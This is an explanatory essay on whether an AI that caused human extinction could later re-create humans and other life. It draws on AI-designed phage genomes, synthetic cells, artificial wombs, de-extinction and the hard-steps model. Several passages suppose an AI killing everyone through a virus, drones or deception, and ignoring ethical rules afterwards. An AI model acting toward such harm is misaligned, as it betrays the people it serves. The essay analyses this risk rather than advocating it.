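In August 2026, researchers led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Two genome language models, which work with DNA sequences much as chatbots work with text, generated thousands of candidates. The team selected nearly 300, then synthesized and assembled 285 of them in *E. coli* cells. Sixteen of the 285, about 6%, produced working viruses.

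Some of these viruses beat the natural virus phiX174 at killing bacteria in direct competition. A mixture of them also killed strains that had become resistant to phiX174. This could lead to treatments for bacterial infections. But in a commentary in the same journal, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University said the work raised biosecurity concerns. They want the law to require companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

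The experiment shows that a system can design something that kills cells without being able to design a cell. The difference in size is large:

| Genome | Approximate length in DNA letters | Compared with phiX174 |
|---|---|---|
| phiX174 | 5,400 | 1 |
| *E. coli* | 4.6 million | 850 times as long |
| Human | 3.1 billion | 570,000 times as long |

Genome length exaggerates the problem, because someone re-creating humans could copy a stored genome instead of inventing one. The availability of living cells is a more important difference. Hie's team supplied instructions, and living *E. coli* cells turned them into viruses. Anyone who attacks people with a virus can rely on the victims' cells in the same way. Someone trying to re-create humans after extinction would have no human cells to use unless some had survived in storage.

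Trial and error is also much faster with viruses. Researchers can find out within hours whether a bacteriophage works, so 269 failures out of 285 are no great setback. It takes around 20 years to find out whether a new human grows up healthy and fertile. An AI could run many attempts at once, but it couldn't learn from the results sooner unless it could simulate human development accurately.

This shows that the biological part of an attack meant to kill everyone could require much less than mastery of biology, though it doesn't show that an AI could kill everyone with a virus. If the rest of the attack relied on drones or deception, the attacker might know very little about how to make a person.

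### If an AI could kill everyone, could it also cure aging?

People often make a similar inference about the benefits of AI, assuming that a system powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure disease and aging if it were aligned. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), shows how much risk such a cure might justify. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

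In the simplest model, people have to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

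(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 97%.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The argument also assumes that aligned superintelligence would bring the cure, rather than inferring this from the power to kill. If the cure added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − (40 ÷ 60), or about 33%.

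The symmetry claim, if true, would justify Bostrom's assumption. If curing aging takes no more capability than killing everyone, any system that could kill everyone could also, if aligned, deliver the 1,400 years. If curing aging takes more capability, some systems could cause extinction but could not offer much in return, and even a small risk from those systems might not be worth taking.

To test how much this matters, suppose we are uncertain whether an aligned system would cure aging immediately or leave life expectancy at 40 years. The table gives the break-even risk with no discounting and with Bostrom's medium discount rate, under which people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it.

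| Chance that an aligned system cures aging | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, confidence in the cure hardly matters, because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain that even a 10% chance of it justifies a 77% risk of death. Confidence matters a great deal to someone who cares less about the distant future, who should accept a risk of no more than 7% if they give the cure a 10% chance.

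Speed matters similarly because re-creating humans could wait, but a cure for aging has to arrive while its patients are still alive. If the cure came 40 years after the launch, the break-even risk would be 93% without discounting and 8% with it. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. A superintelligence might get through trials faster, but it would still have to learn how a treatment affects human bodies over decades.

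Nor does a 97% break-even risk mean that people should accept a 97% risk. They could wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's timing model without discounting, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed share each year, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk falls to 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about nine years. If AI would add only 20 years to life expectancy, they should wait until the risk is 6%, which takes nearly 20 years. The assumption about aging therefore triples the risk people should accept.

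Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban on developing advanced AI, accept that smarter-than-human AI could help cure aging. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call the choice between now and never a "false dichotomy" and say they think people should take the time to do the job properly. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting can also be the best choice, but the best delay is usually less than ten years because people keep dying in the meantime.

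Fewer people would die waiting for superintelligence if people found ways to slow aging without it. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Humanity could then spend 50 years making AI safer, with no more risk of dying during the wait than people now face in less than ten years.

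## What would it take to make human beings again?

Suppose everyone is dead and an AI tries to bring the species back. In the hardest case, it has only data, meaning the human genome and whatever textbooks and recordings remain on its drives. It would have to build the DNA, get it working inside a living cell, grow that cell into a baby without a mother, and raise the baby without living adults. By late 2026, researchers had done parts of most of these jobs, usually with help from living cells or animals.

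| Stage | What it takes | Furthest result by late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A complete human genome in storage that lasts | A human genome on a quartz disc that could last billions of years | Whatever a cell needs that isn't in its DNA sequence |
| DNA | About 6 billion letters in 46 working chromosomes | All 16 yeast chromosomes, with 12 million letters | A full synthetic human chromosome |
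| A living cell | A cell that can read the DNA, feed itself and keep dividing | SpudCell, which falters after about five divisions | A cell that makes its own ribosomes, and then a human egg or embryo |
| Gestation | About 38 weeks of development outside a body | Human embryos to day 14, and sheep fetuses for three to four weeks | Roughly weeks 2 to 20 |
| Upbringing | Care, language, microbes and enough unrelated children | Nothing comparable | Any attempt without human adults |

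### Storing the genome

Storing the genome is the easiest stage. In 2024 a team led by Peter Kazansky used very fast lasers to write the full human genome into a small disc of material equivalent to fused quartz. According to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), the disc can survive temperatures up to 1,000 °C and should last for billions of years. It is kept in a salt cave in Hallstatt, Austria. The team hopes it could one day serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction.

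The team engraved a visual key on the disc in case the finder is a machine or another species that knows nothing about us, though an AI trained on human biology wouldn't need it. The key shows four chemical elements, the four letters of DNA, how they fit together in the double helix, and how genes sit on a chromosome that could go into a cell.

Storage space isn't a problem either. Each DNA letter takes two bits, so the 6.2 billion letters in one person's two sets of chromosomes take up about 1.6 gigabytes. The largest discs of this kind hold 360 terabytes, enough for the genomes of about 230,000 people without compression.

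In August 2026 an international team published the most complete human genome so far. ntv's *Erbgut des Menschen ist nun fast komplett entschlüsselt* (2026) reports that it was the first to cover the chromosomes from both parents. *迄今最全质量最高的人类基因组序列构建完成* (张, 2026) reports that a complete personal genome now costs about $5,000, so sequencing 5,000 people would cost about $25 million.

But the DNA sequence doesn't specify everything a chromosome needs. When a cell divides, it pulls each chromosome into place by a region called the centromere. In baker's yeast, a stretch of about 125 DNA letters determines where the centromere goes. Human centromeres are much larger and depend on epigenetic marks, which are features attached to the DNA rather than spelled out in its sequence (Gambogi, Birchak and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient formation of single-copy human artificial chromosomes*). An AI could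 therefore write every letter correctly and still make a chromosome that dividing cells lose. The same paper reports an efficient way to form artificial human chromosomes, so the problem is solvable, at least for someone with living cells to put them in.

The genome has instructions for making proteins, but a cell already needs working proteins to read those instructions. The Southampton team accepts that nobody can yet make a human, or any other animal or plant, from genetic information alone.

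### Writing the DNA

Machines can make short pieces of DNA to order, but joining them into whole chromosomes is slower. More than 200 researchers spent about ten years rewriting the genome of baker's yeast and finished the last of its 16 chromosomes in 2025 (Molloy, 2025, *Hitchhiker's guide to building life from the genome up*). That December, they still hadn't put all the synthetic DNA into a single cell.

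Writing one set of human chromosomes would take about 2,600 years at the yeast project's pace of 12 million letters a decade. This is far too pessimistic as a forecast, since the researchers were also redesigning the yeast genome, and more teams could work at once.

The researchers ran into several problems. They added short "watermarks" to distinguish synthetic yeast DNA from natural DNA, and some of these watermarks disrupted genes unexpectedly. Some genes they had considered non-essential turned out to matter for growth. Other changes damaged the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Mitochondria have their own DNA, which yeast can't regenerate from scratch, so the researchers had to breed healthy mitochondria back into the damaged strains.

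An AI that copied a natural human genome letter for letter would avoid the mistakes that come from redesign. It would still need a source of mitochondria and a substitute for the living yeast cells that stitched the synthetic pieces into place.

The Synthetic Human Genome Project, or SynHG, is a British collaboration with £10 million from the health charity Wellcome. According to Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes*, the project aims to make one full synthetic human chromosome in five to ten years, and a whole genome is expected to take decades.

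Earlier teams assembled synthetic genomes in microbes, but human chromosomes are too large for that, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project*. Rewriting one inside a human cell is also risky. The cell has two copies of each chromosome, and a change meant for one could affect both. SynHG therefore plans to work in four steps:

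1. Move a human chromosome into a mouse stem cell, which doesn't need it.
2. Replace its DNA with synthetic DNA, piece by piece.
3. Move the finished chromosome into a human cell.
4. Remove the natural copy that it replaces.

*High-fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination* (2025) reports success at every step except the second, writing the chromosome. The team moved human chromosomes 4 and 21 into mouse cells and back without breaking them and with few new mutations, as Highfield describes in *How to Build A Synthetic Human Chromosome*. Both were natural chromosomes, so the writing has yet to begin.

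Mouse cells work well as a temporary place to work on human DNA, but they may be a poor permanent host for it. Shi, Yang and colleagues, in *A programmable platform enabling targeted chromosome substitution and cross-species stability profiling*, replaced the Y chromosome in mice with a human one. The human chromosome was severely unstable, and many of the newborn mice died. Y chromosomes from other mice didn't cause these problems. If no human cells survived, an AI couldn't count on a human genome working in the cells of another mammal.

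### Building a living cell

SpudCell, a synthetic cell from the University of Minnesota, is the nearest anyone has come to assembling a cell from parts. Kate Adamala's team filled a bubble of fatty membrane with a commercial set of 36 enzymes for reading DNA and making proteins, and a genome of 90,000 letters. The genome is about 1/34,000 as long as one set of human chromosomes. According to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, biologists had thought a living cell would need at least 113,000 letters.

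SpudCell's genome has no genes for turning food into energy, so the researchers supply it with smaller bubbles containing sugar, fats, enzymes and ribosomes. SpudCell makes a protein that sits in its membrane and attracts the bubbles. They then merge with the cell and release their contents inside, which feeds the cell and makes it grow.

Earlier teams could not get a synthetic cell to divide as natural cells do, with the help of a cytoskeleton, a network of protein fibers that pulls the two halves apart. Adamala found a simpler method in another laboratory's work. SpudCell's proteins crowd onto the surface of the membrane until the strain bends it and the cell splits. Other groups had made membranes that divide, and others had copied DNA inside artificial cells. In Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, a physicist who has since joined Adamala's research coalition explained that SpudCell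 is new because its own DNA controls both growth and division.

The team also made variants compete. One had a genetic change that made it produce more of the protein that captures food. It grew faster, had more offspring and had outcompeted the original after five generations, by a wider margin when food was scarce. But the researchers introduced the change themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that SpudCell can't yet evolve by itself because its copying enzyme is too accurate to produce useful mutations.

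SpudCells falter after about five divisions, and their ribosomes are the suspected cause. SpudCell has no genes for making ribosomes, so its ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli*. They deteriorate, and as the cells divide, each cell may also end up with too few of them.

Inheritance may be failing as well. SpudCell's genome consists of seven separate circles of DNA, and a daughter cell needs at least one of each. Nothing sorts them before the cell splits, so some daughters miss out. After five divisions only about 30% of the cells still have the full set, as Youmshajekian reports. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, which takes at least 45 rounds of doubling, or nine times as many as SpudCell manages. If cells kept losing DNA at the same rate, the share with a full genome would be

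0.3^9 ≈ 0.00002, or one cell in 50,000.

The team plans to join the seven circles into one chromosome, which would help with inheritance. The ribosomes are a harder problem. Each consists of more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and in bacteria about a third of all ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. According to Science News, nobody has yet made a working one from scratch. Researchers have made progress on simpler parts. *PURE makes PURE* describes a protein-making kit that its developers reassembled from proteins the kit had made. But *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* still describes getting such a kit to reproduce ribosomes as challenging.

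Both sides in the argument over re-creation can therefore cite SpudCell. Its ingredients are non-living chemicals, but living bacteria made the most complicated one, and an AI on a sterilized planet would have no bacteria to make it.

Another experiment shows how much a ready-made cell contributes. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) report killing bacteria with a drug that links the strands of their DNA together. The cells could no longer reproduce, but their membranes and protein-making machinery still worked. The team then inserted a synthetic genome from a related species, and a few of the dead cells came back to life as members of that species. When the dose was too high, none did, probably because the drug had damaged the machinery too.

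Only about 25 cells were revived per batch, from a starting stock of roughly ten billion, and so far the method works only in a small group of closely related bacteria. But the revived cells were alive and formed colonies, which SpudCell can't do. Seidel and colleagues started with nearly everything a cell needs except working DNA, while Adamala started with a list of ingredients. An AI with only data would be worse off than Adamala, since it would have to make the ingredients too.

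Even a self-sufficient SpudCell would be a long way from a human cell. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a living bacterium with only 473 genes by stripping down a natural genome. At the time nobody knew what 149 of them did, according to the institute's *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell*. A human has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a fertilized egg has to use them in the right order to make hundreds of kinds of cells.

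### From embryo to newborn

Researchers can keep human embryos alive outside the body at the very beginning of development, and animal fetuses near the end, but nobody can do it for the weeks between.

To study how pregnancy begins, two teams recreated part of the lining of the womb in small laboratory devices and watched donated human embryos burrow into it, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists learn more about how human embryos implant using artificial wombs*. One embryo reached day 14. The teams stopped there because many countries treat 14 days as the limit for such research, so the experiments don't show how long the embryos could have lasted.

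One of the teams, which includes the biologist Jun Wu, also used embryo models, clusters of stem cells that behave somewhat like early embryos. Making them doesn't require an egg or sperm. Nobody has shown that an embryo model can develop to birth, but if one could, an AI could make a human being from any human cell that it knew how to turn into a stem cell.

Mouse embryos have developed further outside the womb. The Weizmann Institute's *Artificial ‘wombs’ incubate stem cell breakthrough* (2021) reports that Jacob Hanna's team removed them from their mothers at day 5, when each had about 250 cells, and grew them in liquid until day 11. By then they had blood and a beating heart, and were slightly more than halfway through a mouse pregnancy, which lasts about 20 days. Once an embryo grows too large for oxygen to soak through it from the surrounding liquid, it needs a placenta or a substitute.

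Engineers can supply a substitute womb for fetuses that already have an umbilical cord. Vence's *Artificial Womb Supports Premature Fetal Lamb Development* reports that in 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks, starting at a stage equivalent to about 23 weeks in a human fetus. A team in Barcelona connects sheep fetuses through the cord to a machine that adds oxygen to their blood. The fetuses routinely survive for 14 days and at most for 21, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). One sheep, Gaia, was still alive more than a year later, and tests of its brain development were normal.

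Human trials may be close, though developers' estimates differ. In September 2026 the Barcelona team expected a first test within two or three years (Onda Cero, *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos*, 2026). By November its spin-off company was finishing preparations for a trial (El Español, *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos*, 2026). Matt Kemp, who leads a similar project in Australia, thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua, *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026). These estimates may not conflict by much, because a first test can come long before routine use.

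None of these devices could grow a baby from an embryo. They are for babies born at around 22 to 26 weeks, who would spend a few weeks in the liquid and then move to an ordinary incubator. The Philadelphia team says its device is neither meant nor able to support development from conception to birth, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon*.

Doctors count a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilization, so a fetus at 22 weeks of pregnancy is about 20 weeks old. Laboratories can support an embryo for the first two weeks after fertilization, which leaves a gap of about 18 of the 38 weeks between fertilization and birth. During the gap, the organs form and the fetus grows from the size of a pinhead to about the length of a banana. For most of this time, its blood vessels are too small for the tubes that today's artificial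 placentas use.

Growing embryos in culture for longer and using smaller tubes to support younger fetuses might narrow the gap. An AI might also copy the womb more closely. The embryo builds most of the placenta, so it may need only a suitable lining to attach to and a supply of blood, or a substitute, flowing past it. Wu's devices are an early version of that lining.

Wu calls development entirely outside the uterus "science fiction". In the same report, the bioethicist Ana Iltis replies that scientists have often given this kind of reassurance shortly before a breakthrough. Iltis is worried about laboratories growing fetuses for spare organs, but the point applies equally to re-creation. Wu is describing what today's laboratories can do, which is weak evidence about the limits of a much more capable system.

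### Raising the first generation

No experiment comes close to testing the last stage, because every child who has grown up had some contact with people. The nearest evidence comes from Romania's orphanages in the 1980s, where many children got food and shelter but hardly any individual attention, and some had lasting problems with learning and relationships. So machines that only fed the babies wouldn't be enough. Each baby would need a few familiar caregivers that held it, responded to it and stayed for years.

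Nobody knows whether a robot could raise a human infant. A superintelligence would presumably understand infants better than any nursery worker, and it could give every child a full-time caregiver that never got tired. But babies might need something from human faces, skin or voices that nobody has identified because it has never been absent. The AI might find out only after a generation had grown up without it.

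Language should be much easier. An AI that had learned from human writing and speech could talk to the children in thousands of languages. Even without a teacher, children might eventually produce a language of their own. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new sign language after the government opened schools for them in the late 1970s. It became a full language over several years, as new pupils joined. But these children had hearing families and teachers, so they weren't starting from nothing.

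Babies also pick up microbes from the people around them, especially their mothers. These microbes help digest food and train the immune system. Laboratory mice can live and breed without microbes in sterile cages, but their immune systems develop abnormally. Human children could probably survive without the usual microbes too, as long as they stayed somewhere clean. To lead normal lives outdoors, they would need a reasonable substitute, which an AI could grow from frozen samples or perhaps find in other animals.

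The children must also differ genetically to found a population. If an AI had only one man's genome, it could make both girls and boys, because the genome includes an X and a Y chromosome, but the children would otherwise be genetically identical. If they had children together, those children would be twice as inbred as the children of a brother and sister. An AI that planned ahead could avoid this by storing many people's genomes. The genomes of 5,000 people, about the number needed for long-term survival under the rule of thumb, would fill only 2% of one of the largest quartz discs.

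The artificial wombs would have to work for only one generation if the girls grew up fertile and chose to have children. A population of 5,000 adults that doubled every generation would pass 8 billion after 21 generations, or nearly 600 years.

### If cells or embryos survive

Making human beings again would be much easier if some human material were still alive. A frozen embryo already has a full genome, working ribosomes, mitochondria and the right epigenetic marks, so the AI wouldn't need to understand how to make any of them.

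| What survives | What the AI no longer has to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Read a genome | Write the DNA, build a cell, make an embryo, grow it and raise the child |
| Frozen skin or blood cells | Write the DNA and build a cell | Turn the cells into eggs or embryos, then gestation and upbringing |
| Frozen eggs and sperm | Make eggs or embryos from other cells | Fertilization, which clinics do routinely, then gestation and upbringing |
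| Frozen embryos | Everything before gestation | Gestation and upbringing |

Fertility clinics keep large numbers of embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. In July 2025 a healthy boy was born in Ohio from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years. Embryos from thousands of couples would provide plenty of genetic variety.

The nitrogen in the tanks slowly boils away, and if nobody tops it up, the embryos thaw and die within weeks or months. A disaster that killed the clinics' staff and stopped deliveries would soon destroy most of the stock, but it would not affect the quartz disc in its salt cave.

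An AI that expected to want humans again could easily avoid this by keeping perhaps a few thousand embryos frozen for as long as it needed to work out how to gestate them. An AI that caused extinction by accident, or didn't care about humans until later, might have lost that option by the time it wanted it.

### What would stop a superintelligence?

In the table at the start of this section, much of what people can't do is due to rules or limited resources rather than fundamental limits. The 14-day limit and the ban on testing an artificial womb with healthy human embryos are both ethical rules, which an AI that had killed everyone might ignore.

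Writing DNA mostly takes labor. One set of human chromosomes has about 260 times as many letters as the yeast genome. Working at the pace of the yeast project's researchers, 52,000 people could write it in ten years. An AI that ran many copies of itself and had automated laboratories could probably do that much work, and it would no doubt find faster methods.

Missing knowledge is a more serious obstacle. Douglas Blackiston, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, told Science News that the more researchers try to micromanage cells' systems, "the worse we get at it". Small errors in a cell quickly become catastrophic, and natural cells have layers of quality control that synthetic ones lack. The AI's intelligence would help it work out what is wrong, but it would also need to run experiments.

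If only humans had died, a superintelligence would have good material to work with. It could study ribosomes from bacteria and practice using artificial wombs with mice. Any surviving apes would have eggs much like ours. Pregnancy shows that every step is physically possible, so it seems likely that a superintelligence with plenty of time and industry could eventually make living humans, even from data alone. There is much less reason to think it could do so as soon as it could kill everyone.

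If the rest of life had died too, the AI would have to learn from records. Researchers have written down a great deal about cells, but their records leave out anything they haven't noticed, such as a molecule in the egg whose importance nobody suspected. The AI could look for a working substitute by trial and error, since any healthy egg would do.

Trial and error would be slow because some mistakes, such as infertility, would stay hidden until the children grew up. The children from a failed attempt would also be people who needed care.

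## Could the rest of life be rebuilt, or evolve again?

New humans would need other living things for food and oxygen, since nearly all the oxygen in the air comes from plants, algae and bacteria. If a disaster killed much more than humanity, an AI re-creating humans would also have to rebuild some of the life around them. Some people hope that nature would instead recover by itself and perhaps eventually produce another intelligent species.

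### Bringing back an extinct animal

The nearest precedent for rebuilding is de-extinction, the attempt to revive a lost species or create a living stand-in for it. Scientists came closest with the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat. In 1999 they froze skin cells from the last living one, a female that died in 2000. They later removed the nuclei from domestic goats' eggs and used electricity to fuse each egg with an ibex cell. According to *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (2009), the team transferred 208 embryos to 57 surrogate mothers, either Spanish ibexes or ibex-goat hybrids. Seven became pregnant and one gave birth. The kid, born in 2003, had malformed lungs and died within minutes.

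A healthy clone would not have restored the population either. All the frozen cells came from one female, so her clones could have bred only with another kind of ibex.

In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company had edited 20 sites in the DNA of gray wolf cells, transferred the nuclei into dog eggs, and used dogs as surrogates. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction* reports two live births from 45 embryos. Gray wolves and dire wolves share about 99.5% of their DNA, according to Scientific American. In *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*, the biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) puts the rest at about 12 million letters, so Colossal made one edit for every 600,000 differences.

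The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the world's main body of experts on wild dogs, wolves and foxes, rejected the announcement within two weeks. It wrote in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the three pups "are not dire wolves" and that there was no evidence they even looked different from gray wolves. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later agreed about the genetics. "They're grey wolves with 20 edits," she told New Scientist, in remarks quoted in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, adding that the company had said so from the beginning. Colossal says the project's main aim is to develop tools for conservation. The wolves are poor evidence that anyone can restore a species, though they are reasonable evidence that such tools work.

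Progress since then has been modest. Colossal announced two more pups in December 2026, making five, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026). All five descend from two gray wolves, both male. One pup developed female anatomy but is infertile. The company says a self-sustaining population would ideally have 50 founders, and it doesn't plan to release any of the animals into the wild. Colossal first hoped to produce a woolly mammoth by 2028 but has pushed that back to the 2030s, according to Kluger's *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (2026).

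### What would be missing after a wider extinction

All these projects borrowed heavily from living animals:

| Project | Source of the DNA | Source of the eggs | What carried the young | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrenean ibex | Frozen skin cells | Domestic goats | Spanish ibexes and hybrids | Mountains that still exist |
| Edited wolves | Living gray wolves | Dogs | Dogs | A guarded reserve |
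| Woolly mammoth (planned) | Mammoth remains and gene editing | Not yet achieved | An elephant | Colder grassland, now much reduced |

If a disaster killed all large mammals, an AI would have none of these eggs or surrogate mothers. It would face the same gap in artificial gestation as with humans. Birds might be easier because they develop outside the mother. In May 2026, Colossal hatched chicks in a 3D-printed shell with a silicone membrane that lets in oxygen, according to *Bio-Engineering Company Hatches Chicks Out of Completely Artificial Eggs* (Spooky, 2026). But staff filled the shell with the contents of real eggs, so they replaced only the shell, which is the simplest part of an egg to make.

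The first mammal would probably be the hardest to re-create. Once an AI had a herd of healthy goats, it could use their eggs and wombs to bring back ibexes and perhaps other close relatives, but it would have to start again for elephants and whales.

Even a perfect copy of a dire wolf would have nowhere to live as dire wolves once did. The Canid Specialist Group notes that dire wolves hunted animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, which are also extinct, and that gray wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological role.

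### What seed and tissue banks preserve

Stored living cells would save an AI a lot of work. Scientists have made two clones of a Przewalski's horse, an endangered wild horse, from cells frozen in 1980, using domestic horses' eggs and surrogates. *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* reports that the clones carry the genes of a stallion that had few descendants. Those genes are valuable because the roughly 3,000 living Przewalski's horses all descend from 12 animals.

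According to *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, most samples from wild species in such "frozen zoos" are ordinary body cells from adults, often taken after death. These are less convenient than embryos because someone would have to supply an egg as well as a womb.

The collections are also small compared with the variety of life. In June 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal announced a plan to bank DNA from more than 2,300 endangered species (Phelan 2026, *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*). That is about 0.03% of Earth's perhaps eight million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex life.

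Seeds are much better suited to storage, because each one contains a living plant embryo and its first supply of food. An AI would need only soil, water and light to grow it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, keeps more than a million samples at −18 °C. Most are crops, so they would be less useful for rebuilding a rainforest than for feeding people. Some plants, including oaks, avocados and cacao, have seeds that die if they dry out, so ordinary seed banks can't keep them. Even well-stored seeds eventually die, so staff have to grow new ones from time to time.

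### Why a list of genomes is not an ecosystem

In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed 1.3-hectare glass complex in Arizona. Its builders had stocked it with thousands of species and given it a farm, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Over the next 16 months, oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%. Microbes in the rich soil were using it up and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the concrete walls absorbed much of it. The operators had to pump in oxygen. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches thrived.

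The builders started with healthy adult organisms, far more than a list of genomes, and still failed. Sequencing every species inside would not have revealed the problem with the concrete. Genomes also don't specify how many of each species to introduce or in what order. Some animals also have to learn survival skills from their elders. Conservationists once used ultralight aircraft to show young whooping cranes where to migrate.

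But Biosphere 2 was a harsh test, because it held so little air that a small imbalance soon became dangerous. Earth's atmosphere would take far longer to change. A rebuilt ecosystem also doesn't have to copy an old one. In the 1850s the British began planting trees from several continents on Ascension, a dry and almost treeless island in the Atlantic, and a cloud forest now covers its highest mountain. An AI with plenty of time could probably assemble a working ecosystem too, though it might look little like what had been lost. But soil microbes, insects and seabirds already on Ascension helped the forest grow, and a sterilized planet would have none of them.

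### How long Earth will stay habitable

If nobody rebuilt anything, life would have a limited time to recover. The sun is slowly brightening, which warms Earth. As Earth warms, rain dissolves rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Most earlier studies concluded that plants would have too little carbon dioxide to survive in about a billion years.

Recent estimates are longer. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued that the removal of carbon dioxide may depend only weakly on temperature. In that case plants would last up to 1.86 billion years, until heat killed them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a more detailed climate model and got 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. The longest estimates assume that some plants can survive at 65 °C. Large animals couldn't,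 so a billion years is still a sensible round figure for animals like us.

A billion years is a very long time for evolution. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, and the large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. Whether a billion years is long enough for intelligence to evolve again depends on how unlikely that is.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet. On Earth, it took a large fraction of the planet's habitable lifetime to appear. Evolution and the aging of the sun are largely separate processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if they naturally took about the same time. If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far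 longer than a planet has. We find ourselves on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time because only those planets have anyone to observe them.

If a million people each had a day to solve a puzzle that takes a century on average, a few would get lucky and solve it. If you interviewed only those few, they would all report finishing within a day, and you couldn't tell whether the puzzle usually takes a month or a thousand years.

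Carter's model has *n* "hard steps" that must happen in order, each of which would usually take longer than the time available. The chance of finishing them all by time *t* rises roughly as tⁿ, so success tends to come late. On average, 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period is left when the last step happens. If life could have begun 4.2 billion years ago and Earth has R billion years left, then

R = (4.2 + R) ÷ (n + 1), or n = 4.2 ÷ R.

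When Carter was writing, scientists thought about four billion years were left, which implies one hard step. One billion years would imply about four hard steps, and 1.86 billion about two. Graham and colleagues also conclude that a longer future implies fewer hard steps.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, 2021) used the dates of major evolutionary steps to estimate how long each one usually takes. The four steps in their main version are the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They began with almost no assumptions, allowing average waiting times from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. Before they used the dates, they put an 18% probability on combinations of waiting times that gave intelligence more than a 1% chance of appearing before Earth became uninhabitable. That probability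 fell to 0.03% once they accounted for the dates and for the fact that we could only observe a planet where intelligence evolved.

The result depends on allowing such long waiting times. Combinations that give intelligence at least a 10% chance would receive half the probability only if one assumed from the start that no step takes more than about four billion years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit too restrictive. They also accept that their conclusion fails if our own existence is evidence that observers are common, which philosophers dispute.

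### Perhaps there were no hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for our late arrival, which is that Earth couldn't have supported humans for most of its history. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level, and the air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. Once conditions were right, intelligence may have been fairly likely to evolve.

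Steps that seem to have happened only once needn't be improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first species to take it may have kept others from taking it, as humans may have done to Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model, but they propose testing their own with telescopes. If they are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

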